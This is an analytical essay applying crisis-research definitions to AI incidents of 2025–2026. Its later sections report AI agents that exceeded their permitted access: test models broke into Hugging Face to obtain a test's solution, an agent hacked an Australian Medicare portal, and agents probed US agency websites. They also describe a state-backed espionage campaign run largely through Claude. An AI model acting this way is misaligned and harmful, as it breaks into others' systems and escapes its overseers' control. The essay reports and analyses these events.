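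The best defence of the condition is that it identifies a particular danger, a dispute getting out of control. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Fischerkeller quotes, thought that a situation "confidently believed to involve no danger of things getting out of hand" was not a crisis. In an interstate dispute, each government's attempt to protect itself can frighten the other into doing something worse, whereas repairing a broken power grid does not make it more dangerous. Since Brecher hoped that the project's findings might help to prevent wars, he had good reason to study interstate disputes separately.

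An event's absence from the data also doesn't mean it was minor. The ICB researchers omitted the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people in over a dozen countries.

A compromise would be to collect every grave event and record expected hostilities as a variable. That would give forecasters the non-crises they need, but someone would have to decide which events were grave enough to include, and the list could easily run to many thousands.

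The condition is therefore worth keeping for Brecher's purpose. The objection is much stronger against anyone who uses the condition to decide which emergencies deserve a leader's attention.

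## Near crises: threat and urgency without expected fighting

Ministers who face a deadly blackout but do not expect a war perceive threat and urgency, two of the three conditions in Brecher's definition of a crisis. Disputes that meet only these two conditions are called near crises, and researchers had no dataset of them until 2019, when Iakhnis and James published a list of 86. Iakhnis and James also require the threat to come from another state, so a serious AI incident caused by a private company's faulty software may not count as a near crisis.

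### How the researchers found 86 cases

Iakhnis and James wanted to know where crises come from, which the main ICB data cannot show because they leave out disputes that stopped short of becoming crises. Their new list covers only near crises that never became crises, from December 1918 to the end of 2015.

For each month of that period, two team members separately searched news archives, using keywords such as "crisis", "clash" and "borders". The whole team then discussed the results and kept any candidate that at least a third of them supported. Next, the researchers turned to academic books and articles, because they could exclude a case based on news reports alone but needed scholarly sources to include one. To include a case, they had to document a threat to basic values and finite time to respond, and show that the case was international rather than domestic. If they still disagreed,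 they asked a regional expert.

About half of the candidates failed at the first stage. Of those that reached the second, roughly a quarter entered the dataset and a tenth remained undecided. The undecided candidates went to an expert, who accepted about three-quarters of them. At those rates, about 16 of every 100 candidates would have become near crises.

One of the rejected cases shows how hard these judgements are. Iakhnis and James left out a dispute between China and the Soviet Union in December 1963, when 100,000 refugees had crossed the border from Xinjiang, because they judged that it did not threaten either state's basic values. But their list includes a near crisis between the same two states, called "Xinjiang Refugees", from September 1963 to August 1964. These appear to be the same dispute, and if so, the researchers both rejected it and listed it as a near crisis.

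In a pilot project, team members agreed more than 85 per cent of the time before they discussed their answers. This is encouraging, but simple percentages can overstate coders' reliability when most candidates are rejected. Two people who each rejected 90 per cent of candidates at random would still agree on 82 per cent of them. Iakhnis and James knew that a simple percentage was not enough, and planned to recode some cases to check for random and systematic errors.

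### Whether only the hostility condition can be missing

Iakhnis and James's argument that only the hostility condition can be missing depends partly on the claim that leaders who expect fighting must already believe that time is limited. James was later one of the researchers behind *The Near Crisis Project* (Gonzalez, van Wijk and colleagues, 2023), which revised that claim. *The Near Crisis Project* proposed a category called the heightened risk episode, in which leaders perceive a threat and a heightened probability of hostilities, but no finite time to respond. Its example is the dispute over China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. American ships and aircraft pass through what China considers its territory, and any passage could lead to a clash, but neither government believes it has to settle the dispute by a certain date. The team had no data on these episodes yet, so nobody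 knows how common they are.

Suppose two rival states both used AI systems to watch a disputed border, and the systems occasionally mistook a farmer's truck for an armoured vehicle. Leaders on both sides might see a threat and think a clash had become more likely, but see no deadline for responding. The situation would then meet Brecher's first and third conditions but not the second, so it would be neither a crisis nor a near crisis.

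The line between a near crisis and a crisis is also less firm than the definitions suggest. According to the Near Crisis Project, the research team's website, a near crisis involves no "large-scale" military hostilities for the moment, but in the main ICB data, small clashes count as hostilities.

The difference matters in a case from April 2008, when Georgia released a video that it said showed a Russian fighter shooting down one of its drones. Gonzalez and colleagues call this a near crisis because Georgian leaders did not expect a Russian invasion soon. But they could well have expected Russia to shoot down another drone, so a coder working on the main ICB data might have called it a crisis. Georgia's sense of urgency faded after United Nations inspectors held Russia responsible in late May. Russian leaders still wanted to stop Georgia from joining NATO, and the two countries were at war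 by early August.

### How near crises differ from crises

Iakhnis and James compared their 86 cases with 470 international crises. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Feature | Near crises | Crises |
|---|---|---|
| A violent act set it off | 19 of 86 (22%) | 220 of 470 (47%) |
| Outside a protracted conflict | 57 of 86 (66%) | 196 of 470 (42%) |
| Only one or two states involved | 55 of 86 (64%) | 96 of 470 (20%) |
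| States that share a border | 32 of 84 (38%) | 321 of 470 (68%) |
| States far apart | 41 of 84 (49%) | 92 of 470 (20%) |
| In the Middle East | 15 of 86 (17%) | 72 of 470 (15%) |

Iakhnis and James swapped two percentages in their figures on distance. They printed 20 per cent next to the 321 crises between neighbouring states and 68 per cent next to the 92 crises between distant states. They repeated the mistake in their discussion, where they called it slightly surprising that crises should occur mostly between distant states.

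The counts are almost certainly right, because they reproduce the statistical test result that Iakhnis and James reported and the swapped figures do not. Read correctly, the data agree with earlier research that found neighbours more likely to get into disputes. The International Crisis Behavior Project offers the first version of the near-crisis data on its website and mentions no correction there. Anyone quoting the percentages should also check the version of Iakhnis and James's article that appeared in a printed issue of the journal in 2021.

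Many AI malfunctions would more closely resemble the near crises. If an American company's system failed in a Kenyan port, there would be no violent act, protracted conflict or shared border. Past cases suggest that Kenyan leaders would probably not expect fighting, even if they treated the failure as a dispute with Washington.

However, part of the difference between the two groups comes from the definitions. Leaders are more likely to expect fighting after a violent act, so fewer violent cases can qualify as near crises. Iakhnis and James also tested each feature separately, so the effect of a shared border may partly reflect old hostility, since many protracted conflicts are between neighbours.

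The features that distinguish near crises from crises do not always explain which crises become wars. Crises in the Middle East were more likely to end in war, although the region had about the same share of near crises as of crises. A shared border did not clearly make war more likely once a crisis had begun, so distance seems to matter more for whether leaders start to expect fighting than for whether a crisis becomes a war.

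None of this is enough to predict which near crises will become crises. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Tipping Points*, argue that features such as military strength and past tension can identify pairs of states at risk, but not what finally sets off a crisis. They cite a model that picked out 125 high-risk cases, of which only 44 led to a dispute. Prediction is difficult partly because adversaries hide their plans and try to surprise each other. A malfunctioning program has no plans to hide, so this problem is smaller at the start of such an incident, but it returns once two governments begin to argue about who is to blame.

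### A false alarm: the Black Brant rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile. Gonzalez and colleagues report that it was rising along a likely path for a surprise attack that could have hit important Russian targets within ten minutes.

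Norway had written to Russia and its other neighbours on 21 December to announce the launch, according to Chatham House, a British international affairs research institute. The information did not reach the radar operators, and historians disagree about where the letter went astray.

According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the Russian General Staff then activated the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The officials discussed whether to fire an interceptor at the rocket. But Russia's early-warning satellites showed no sign that the United States was preparing a wider attack, and within minutes analysts found that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The alarm lasted just under half an hour.

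Yeltsin told the press the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts this. In a 2020 interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History*, he said that the alarm was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and that officials could plausibly have staged the scene with the briefcase a day later. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and the Kremlin may have wanted to remind the West of its nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Museum quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who testified in 1996 that Russia had gone on some sort of alert, but "not a full strategic alert".

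These disagreements affect how the case should be classified. If Yeltsin had the briefcase open while he discussed shooting at the rocket, he probably thought fighting was more likely than he had an hour earlier, which would make the incident a full crisis, though a very short one. If Podvig is right, Yeltsin perceived nothing until the danger had passed, and the incident may not even have been a near crisis. It best fits the definition of a near crisis if Yeltsin heard of the rocket in time but the satellite data quickly persuaded him that no attack was under way.

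Iakhnis and James also list Norway as an actor in this near crisis. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the Norwegians did not know about the alarm until it was over, so Norwegian leaders could not have perceived a threat or a deadline while it lasted.

The rocket scare is a useful comparison for an AI malfunction that looks like an attack. The rocket had not malfunctioned, and Chatham House concludes that the radar also worked as intended, but its operators lacked information that another part of their government should have passed on. Satellites then gave Russian leaders separate evidence. After an AI incident, a cloud company's records might provide such evidence, though ministers would have to trust the company and engineers might need days to read the records.

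### A lethal error: Korean Air Lines Flight 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983, a Korean airliner flying from New York to Seoul via Alaska strayed into Soviet airspace because of an error made while it was on autopilot. An American spy plane was nearby, waiting to observe a Soviet missile test. According to Chatham House, the paths of the two aircraft crossed on Soviet radar, and ground controllers then lost the spy plane and followed the airliner instead. A Soviet fighter pilot reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but nobody on the ground took this as a sign that it was civilian. He shot it down on orders, killing all 269 people on board, including a member of the US Congress.

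President Reagan called the Soviet shootdown of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 a massacre. Iakhnis and James nevertheless list it as a near crisis for the United States, South Korea and the Soviet Union, lasting until the end of September 1983. American leaders knew who had fired, and the two superpowers were in a protracted conflict. If they did not expect fighting even then, leaders might not expect it after an AI malfunction that killed a few hundred people, especially if nobody had given an order to fire.

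Iran Air Flight 655 is a similar case with the roles changed. In July 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iakhnis and James list the incident as a near crisis for both Iran and the United States.

In both cases, however, a superpower fired, and any government would have good reason not to fight a superpower. The outcome might have been different if a much weaker country had shot down an American airliner. The two cases are therefore better evidence of how governments would respond if a Chinese or American AI system killed people abroad than if a small country's system killed Americans.

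The Korean case also shows how a near crisis can make the next false alarm more dangerous. On 26 September, less than four weeks later, Soviet warning satellites mistook reflected sunlight for five American missiles. The downing of the airliner had deepened mistrust, which Chatham House argues made such a warning more believable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm anyway. By most accounts, senior officials did not discuss the suspected attack at the time. This may be why Iakhnis and James do not list the incident, even though an automated warning system had failed at one of the worst moments of the Cold War.

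### A company's technology: the Toshiba affair, 1986–88

The near crisis over Toshiba Machine, which sold the Soviet Union tools for making quieter submarine propellers, is the closest match for an AI company's technology reaching a rival state. Iakhnis and James list the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union as its actors and date it from December 1986 to 23 August 1988, when Reagan signed a trade act that included sanctions on the company.

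The Soviet Union already had the machines by the end of 1986, and the United States could not take them back, just as no government could undo the theft of a model's weights. Iakhnis and James still found that leaders had finite time to respond. American leaders presumably wanted to improve submarine detection before more of the quieter submarines went to sea, while Japanese leaders had to act before Congress voted on sanctions. This case supports the view that leaders can face a deadline even when they cannot undo the original loss.

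Toshiba Machine had acted for profit and without its government's permission, but the affair could still count as a threat from another state because the Soviet navy benefited. The same would be true of stolen model weights if leaders thought a rival government had them. A malfunction usually benefits no rival state. If a Japanese company's software had shut down American ports by mistake, American leaders might have been just as angry with Tokyo, but no hostile state would have gained a weapon.

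### A hijacking: Indian Airlines Flight 814, 1999

Five men hijacked an Indian Airlines flight from Kathmandu to Delhi on 24 December 1999. The aircraft landed in Kandahar, in Taliban-held Afghanistan. The hijackers killed one passenger and demanded that India release militants from its prisons. On 31 December, India freed three militants, and the remaining hostages went home.

Indian leaders faced a threat to their citizens' lives and had little time to act. Iakhnis and James list India as the only actor, so they evidently accepted a near crisis that began with a group rather than a state. This would help bring some AI misuse into the near-crisis category. If a gang abroad used AI agents to lock hospital records and demanded payment by Friday, leaders would face much the same choice between paying and risking lives.

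The hijacking may still meet the requirement of a threat from another state, though. Indian ministers blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in it, and the two countries had fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir months earlier. The Taliban controlled the airport where the hostages were held. Indian leaders could easily have believed that they faced a hostile government as well as five hijackers. A threat from a gang with no suspected state backing would be harder to reconcile with the requirement.

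### Whether a private company's malfunction can qualify

Iakhnis and James use the phrase "a threat from another state" both in their definition and in their explanation of why some near crises have only one actor. In August 1950, for instance, Bulgaria ordered the Turks living there to leave within three months. Turkish leaders feared the cost and danger of a sudden influx of refugees. Bulgaria had created the problem deliberately and felt no threat or urgency, so only Turkey was in a near crisis.

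The instructions for selecting cases seem looser. Team members had to show that a case was international, and a danger can cross a border without a state causing it. At least one listed case is also hard to fit under the stricter wording. In July 1990, a domestic Islamist group stormed the parliament of Trinidad and Tobago and took the prime minister hostage. Trinidad is the only actor listed. The group had links with Libya, but the immediate danger came from gunmen inside the country.

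The choice between the two readings matters most when a foreign company's system fails. The table applies both readings to hypothetical AI incidents in which leaders perceive a threat and a deadline but do not expect fighting. Its answers are inferences from the wording.

| AI incident | If the threat must come from another state | If the case must only be international |
|---|---|---|
| A grid operator's own system causes a blackout at home | Not a near crisis | Not a near crisis |
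| A foreign company's faulty system shuts down ports | Only if leaders blame the company's government | Near crisis |
| A gang abroad locks hospital records | Only if leaders suspect a state behind the gang | Near crisis |
| Thieves steal a model's weights for a rival government | Near crisis | Near crisis |

The Bhopal disaster offers some support for the stricter reading. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the firm that ran the plant. Indian leaders faced a grave threat and had to act quickly, but Iakhnis and James do not list the disaster as a near crisis. India pursued Union Carbide in court and agreed a settlement with it in 1989.

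The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 is also missing from the list, and its absence is harder to explain. The Soviet state owned the reactor, and governments across Europe had to decide within days whether milk and vegetables were safe, so the explosion could reasonably be called a threat from another state. The researchers may have required a hostile act, or their search may have missed Chernobyl because keywords such as "conflict" and "clash" are better for finding disputes than industrial accidents.

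*Understanding Near Crises and Escalation in World Politics* (Lobell, James and colleagues, 2025) describes near crises as time-sensitive disputes between states, "and even with violent non-state actors". This makes it easier to include an AI-assisted attack by a militia, but does not help much with an incident involving a software company, which is not a violent group.

A malfunction becomes a dispute only when a government blames someone and demands something. If Germany's ports stopped working because of a French company's AI system, German ministers would at first face an emergency but have no dispute with France. They might enter a near crisis a week later if the French government refused to make the company hand over its records and the ports were running out of storage. The category would then describe the dispute between the two governments rather than the malfunction that led to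 it.

Most AI malfunctions would therefore fall outside both categories, including those that are most urgent for the people affected.

### The near crises that nobody noticed

Iakhnis and James found only 86 near crises, compared with 476 international crises in the ICB data for the same period, even though a near crisis has to meet fewer conditions. They take the low count partly as confirmation that near crises are unusual events on the edge of something worse. But they also warn that mild disputes seldom make headlines and are easy to miss, especially in the early decades.

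The gaps in their list suggest that they missed many near crises. The list has none that began between February 1932 and December 1943, though some disputes in those years may have become full crises instead. Only three of the 86 near crises involve a state in sub-Saharan Africa. The Near Crisis Project has since described a more targeted search in Africa and Asia.

Missing cases could also affect the comparison with crises. Violence attracts reporters, so the disputes the team missed were probably less violent than the ones it found. If so, the true share of near crises that began with violence is below 22 per cent.

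Near crises over AI might be even harder to find. A government that suspected a foreign company's model of damaging its water supply might raise the matter through its embassy, get the system switched off within days and say nothing in public. The company would not want to publicize the failure, and neither government would want to reveal how vulnerable its systems were. Researchers who relied on news archives would then find no record of the dispute.

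## How governments read the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Some AI incidents became public in 2025 and 2026. After one, a prime minister told reporters in detail what he had learned and when. In July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to. The misuse cases are an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group, and a wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026.

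No ICB researcher appears to have coded any of these events, so every score here is an inference. The evidence consists of public statements, press reports and, for Australia, emails that the government released. Public statements are imperfect evidence of what leaders perceive. Governments' actions are somewhat better evidence, especially whom they called, which agency they put in charge and whether they put forces on alert.

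### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an internal test of hacking ability, and the models breached Hugging Face to get the test's solution. OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

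Ten days later, a bulletin from Thailand's cybersecurity agency, *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026), listed customers of other AI infrastructure services among the victims. The incident was a malfunction because OpenAI had wanted its models to attack a test target but not Hugging Face.

Most of the early public reactions came from people outside government. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), experts asked for better testing and more talks between the United States and China. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, joined calls for more oversight of AI companies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more sceptical, pointing out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are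 powerful.

None of these people belonged to the small group whose perceptions count under Brecher's definition. President Trump already connected advanced AI with national security before OpenAI's announcement. In June he had signed an executive order that let the federal government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before their release. His existing worry would count only if the break-in made it worse, and there is no public evidence that it did.

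There is just as little evidence that any head of government believed the time to act would run out. The urgency was among engineers. The list of victims was still growing at the end of July, so companies had good reason to check their systems quickly. Thai officials likewise treated the news as a technical warning to people who run computer networks.

The third condition is easier to judge, because one American company's models had broken into another and there was no foreign opponent. Even if American forces had gone on alert on 22 July, that would have proved little, because Iran would have been a far likelier reason than the break-in at Hugging Face. ABC News was also carrying headlines that week about the death of an American service member and about whether the United States would escalate against Iran.

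### How the news reached Canberra

OpenAI's next disclosure involved a government and is by far the best documented of these cases. In June 2026, OpenAI researchers had an internal model look up public spending figures for medicines. The agent broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

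OpenAI found the break-in after the Hugging Face incident, while reviewing billions of its models' past test and training runs. The table is based on the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York and on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Dates are in Australian time.

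| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who in the Australian government knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | Nobody |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in | Nobody |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public | Nobody, because no one reads the email that day |
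| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check | Agency staff |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the flaw is real, and their chief alerts other executives | Agency executives |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency | Intelligence officials |
| About 18 September | Services Australia tells Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister | A minister |
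| 19 September | The news reaches the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who hears of it that weekend | The prime minister |
| 24 September | Albanese speaks to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and informs the public | Everyone |

Albanese's office therefore heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened and nine days after OpenAI sent its email. According to Stone (2026), *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, OpenAI took 54 days to discover what its agent had done and about 30 more to report it. Stone argues that even if OpenAI never intended the break-in, it was responsible for telling the government once it knew.

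The wording of the email also mattered. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency's security staff, so the people who handle tip-offs from the public began by checking whether the flaw existed. The matter left the agency only after they confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday.

### A serious matter with minor effects

Albanese's language in New York suggests he perceived a threat. He told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern" and called the situation unacceptable. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems.

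But Albanese also said that the portal held non-sensitive statistics and investigators had found no sign of wider damage to the agency's network. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, went further the same day. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government took the matter very seriously but that its impact was "relatively minor". Marles is Australia's defence minister, so he would have been among the first to hear of any military danger.

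The company's conduct seems to have worried Albanese most. When a journalist asked whether he objected to the delay or to the manner of the notice, he said both. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also reports his complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. OpenAI's notice, a late email to the wrong mailbox, gave him good reason to be angry, but it hardly threatened a basic value.

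Albanese came closer to naming a basic value when he said that humans must remain in control of AI and that Australia needed guardrails to protect its way of life. In Brecher's terms, this could be a high-priority value of his government, if not a core value of the state. But the danger he described was mostly in the future. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November he again called the direct implications minor and said that incidents in other areas might be more serious.

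Officials reached a similar view. Albanese's department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), led a review of the government's response. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the incident mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about how well prepared Australia was.

Neither the "extreme concern" nor the "relatively minor" can be taken entirely at face value. The government was planning a law on AI standards, which gave it a motive to make the break-in sound alarming, and a journalist in New York asked Albanese more or less directly whether the timing helped his argument. The government also had a motive to sound calm, because Australians depend on Medicare and its own agency had taken more than a day to open an email.

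Ministers may also have been more frightened at first than they later admitted. Albanese said it was not clear what had happened when he first heard of the incident, on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. For a day or two he could have feared that the agent had taken patients' records. A private message from that weekend showing such fear could change the score. The messages Information Age describes instead show worry that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

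The first condition is therefore partly met. Australian leaders seem to have perceived a threat from increasingly capable AI, and the break-in made that threat more vivid. There is much less evidence that they thought the break-in itself endangered basic values.

### An urgent review of something already over

Albanese's announcement of an "urgent and immediate review" sounds like a response to a deadline, although the agent had entered the portal three months earlier and OpenAI had found no evidence that it kept any access. Staff at Services Australia had begun to fix and strengthen their systems on 14 September, days before any minister knew of the problem.

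Ministers still had some reasons to hurry. Investigators did not yet know which other systems the agent had entered, and other attackers might find similar weaknesses. At the end of September, the government told departments to urgently review their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). If Albanese believed Australia had only a short time to repair those systems before someone did real damage, the second condition was met.

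His timetable for everything else was slower. The government accepted 18 recommendations in November and planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A government can want to act soon without facing a deadline, as in the hypothetical case of the faulty medical system.

An episode in October shows a deadline more clearly. Security researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a widely used programming language, and the government took several of its websites offline to repair them. Nobody had yet broken in, but once other people could learn of the flaws, officials had to finish the repairs before an attacker used them.

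The most definite deadline in September was about publicity. Government staff wanted Albanese to speak publicly before OpenAI did, but they did not know when the company would. Speaking second would have embarrassed the government without threatening a basic value, so this deadline does not help to meet the second condition.

Speed alone is also a poor guide to whether a government sees an incident as a crisis. Albanese announced his taskforce five days after the news reached his office, about as quickly as Kennedy announced the quarantine of Cuba, even though Kennedy's advisers were discussing air strikes while Albanese's were arranging a review.

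### An apology instead of an alert

The Australian case clearly does not meet the hostility condition. None of the steps Albanese announced involved the armed forces. He stayed at the United Nations meetings in New York, and the complaint he described went to the head of a company. He asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the case to the Australian Federal Police. He also referred the case to a parliamentary committee on AI.

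The Australian Signals Directorate's help with the investigation is not a sign that ministers expected fighting. The directorate belongs to the defence portfolio, but it also advises the whole government on cybersecurity, and it would probably have had the same role if a teenager had broken into the portal.

OpenAI seemed to be trying to keep a customer. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised, admitted that it should have responded better and offered to help develop ways for AI companies and governments to report such incidents. It also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local taskforce. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee in early October, at a hearing where Anthropic also appeared.

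In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, and it agreed to consider a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. The PM&C reviewers also recommended closer ties with AI companies, including staff exchanges and more research in Australia, which suggests that the government did not expect to fight them.

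All of this fits the argument that leaders have no opponent when an AI from an ally's company malfunctions. But the case is an easy test of that argument, because Australia and the United States are close allies, the damage was slight and OpenAI confessed. The confession matters most, because Australian officials learned from the same email that there had been a break-in and who was responsible. By 24 September, PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review could describe the cause as misaligned activity by an OpenAI model, meaning that the model had acted against its developer's intentions.

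If Services Australia had noticed the intruder in June, its staff would have seen an unknown party reading government files, with no reason to suspect a company's research project. Officials might well have suspected a foreign intelligence service. Even in September, when OpenAI's account was already public, a journalist asked Albanese whether a state actor was behind the agent. Because the agency did not notice the intruder in June, the case offers no evidence about the uncertain days when leaders are most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

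Australian procedures might not have helped officials through such a period. The PM&C reviewers found that the government had good, well-tested processes for malicious cyber activity but had not designed them to recognise an incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the problem was, they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the technical repair. As a result, the government underreacted for a few days in September. If the intruder were unidentified and the relationship worse, processes designed for malicious activity could just as easily lead officials to look for an attacker.

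The case probably would not meet the stricter definition of a near crisis either, which requires a threat from another state. Albanese blamed OpenAI and did not hold the American government responsible.

### The same agents on American websites

On 25 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had also tried to get into the websites of several US federal agencies and a university over the previous months. Nobody had told the agents to hack anything, according to the Spanish news agency EFE's account of the investigation, which CNN Chile published as *Tras el caso de Australia* (2026). Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, named the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education.

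These agencies matter to the economy, but searching their websites for data is a weak threat to it. The attempts had also happened during testing, so when they were reported, leaders had nothing obvious to stop. And because OpenAI is an American company, any threat came from within the country, so ICB coders would have no foreign state to record, regardless of what the agents had taken.

A photograph published with Stone's article shows Altman arriving at the White House on 24 September for a state dinner in honour of China's president, Xi Jinping. Australia revealed its breach that day, and the New York Times reported the American ones the next day. The White House may have sent the invitation weeks earlier, and Trump may not have known what the newspaper was about to publish. Still, the White House was not treating Altman or Xi as an enemy that evening, and the United States announced a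 channel for AI incidents with China after the same summit.

Outside the countries affected, the story could be reported as ordinary foreign news. In Mexico, *Agentes de OpenAI intentaron vulnerar sitios públicos* (Valdez, 2026) appeared in the world pages of a regional newspaper and described the Australian breach as the most important case. The newspaper's emphasis is almost no evidence of what Mexico's president thought, so it would be unwise to score Mexico on any of the three conditions.

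### A rival state's spies

The 2025 espionage campaign is a harder test because it had a deliberate attacker with ties to a rival state. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, against about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a few cases, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

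Anthropic spent the next ten days or so banning accounts, warning victims and working with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November. China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved.

Spying on government agencies can threaten a state's security or influence, so the first condition may well have been met for some of the targets. But Anthropic did not name them, and it is difficult to judge how a government perceived the spying without knowing which government to study. The United States is the natural candidate, because Anthropic is American and China is the United States' main rival. American leaders have lived with Chinese cyber espionage for two decades, however, and a president might not regard the threat as different because AI did so much more of the work.

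The deadline is also uncertain. Anthropic had closed the accounts before it published its findings, so this campaign was over or at least much weakened. Leaders could still have believed they had little time before other groups copied the method. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing in December. This suggests that members of Congress wanted answers fairly soon, but a congressional committee is not the highest leadership of the United States.

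Trump does not appear to have thought that hostilities with China had become more likely. He met Xi in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed a truce in their trade dispute, about six weeks after Anthropic discovered the campaign and two weeks before it told the public. He may not have been told about the campaign, or he may have known and decided that one more spying operation was not worth losing the truce over.

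A defender of the hostility condition could say that research on cyberattacks would predict this. A critic could reply that spying is a special case, because states do it to one another constantly and usually respond with expulsions, indictments or nothing. The critic has a point, since if the same group had used the same model to shut down a power station, its victims would have had much better reason to fear that worse would follow.

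### Many attackers at once

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the ones it had seen. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

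A wave like this is hard for ICB coders to classify because they look for one trigger and one date. The codebook's phrase "situational change" could cover a general rise in attacks, but coders would struggle to find the day a prime minister or president began to see the rise as a threat. The wave also has no single victim, since unconnected attackers may have hit a hospital, a water company and a small business in the same week.

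The risk to infrastructure is the strongest reason to count the first condition as met, since water and electricity matter to any government. The warnings also carried some urgency, because an organisation that can prevent an attack by updating its systems has to do so before the attackers arrive. But the warnings came from specialists, and their advice was for people who run computer networks. British and American leaders may have agreed with the warnings without feeling that they had to make a decision themselves by a certain date.

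Whether a government expected hostilities would depend on who the attackers were. Police deal with most criminals who use rented software, and the FBI is a police agency as well as an intelligence service. If investigators traced an attack on a power grid to a rival state's armed forces, that attack would need to be scored separately from the rest of the wave. The FBI has only just published its warning, so it is too early to know how political leaders will respond.

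### Scoring the incidents

None of these events shows clear signs that leaders expected military hostilities. This is consistent with the argument that most AI incidents fail the third condition, but the support is limited because the known damage was also modest in every case. Governments that responded only to the amount of harm, regardless of whether there was an enemy, would have reacted just as calmly.

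The espionage campaign comes closest to separating the two explanations, because a state was suspected of being behind it. Blaming a rival state was not enough to make leaders expect fighting in that case, but the campaign also did little visible harm. The most useful case would be a malfunction or a rival state's attack that killed many people, and fortunately neither is on the list.

For the same reason, none of the four malfunction and misuse events would clearly meet the harm threshold in the forecast suggested earlier. One of the autumn attacks might, but a general warning is not enough to tell.

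These cases are too few to settle the matter. Scoring OpenAI's break-ins in Australia and the United States separately gives five results, none of which meets the third condition. Even if they were a random sample, they would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with as many as 45 per cent of all incidents meeting that condition. The sample is far from random because companies or governments chose to disclose these incidents, and a government that really feared an attack might have kept the incident secret.

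| Event and the leaders scored | Threat to basic values | Finite time to respond | Expected military hostilities | Confidence | Evidence that would change the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026: United States | Probably not | Probably not | No | Moderate | Records showing that the break-in alarmed Trump or his closest advisers, or that they suspected foreign involvement |
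| OpenAI agents on Australian government websites, disclosed September 2026: Australia | Partly | Weakly | No | High for hostilities, low for the other two | Messages from 19 to 24 September showing that Albanese feared for patients' records or thought a foreign state was responsible |
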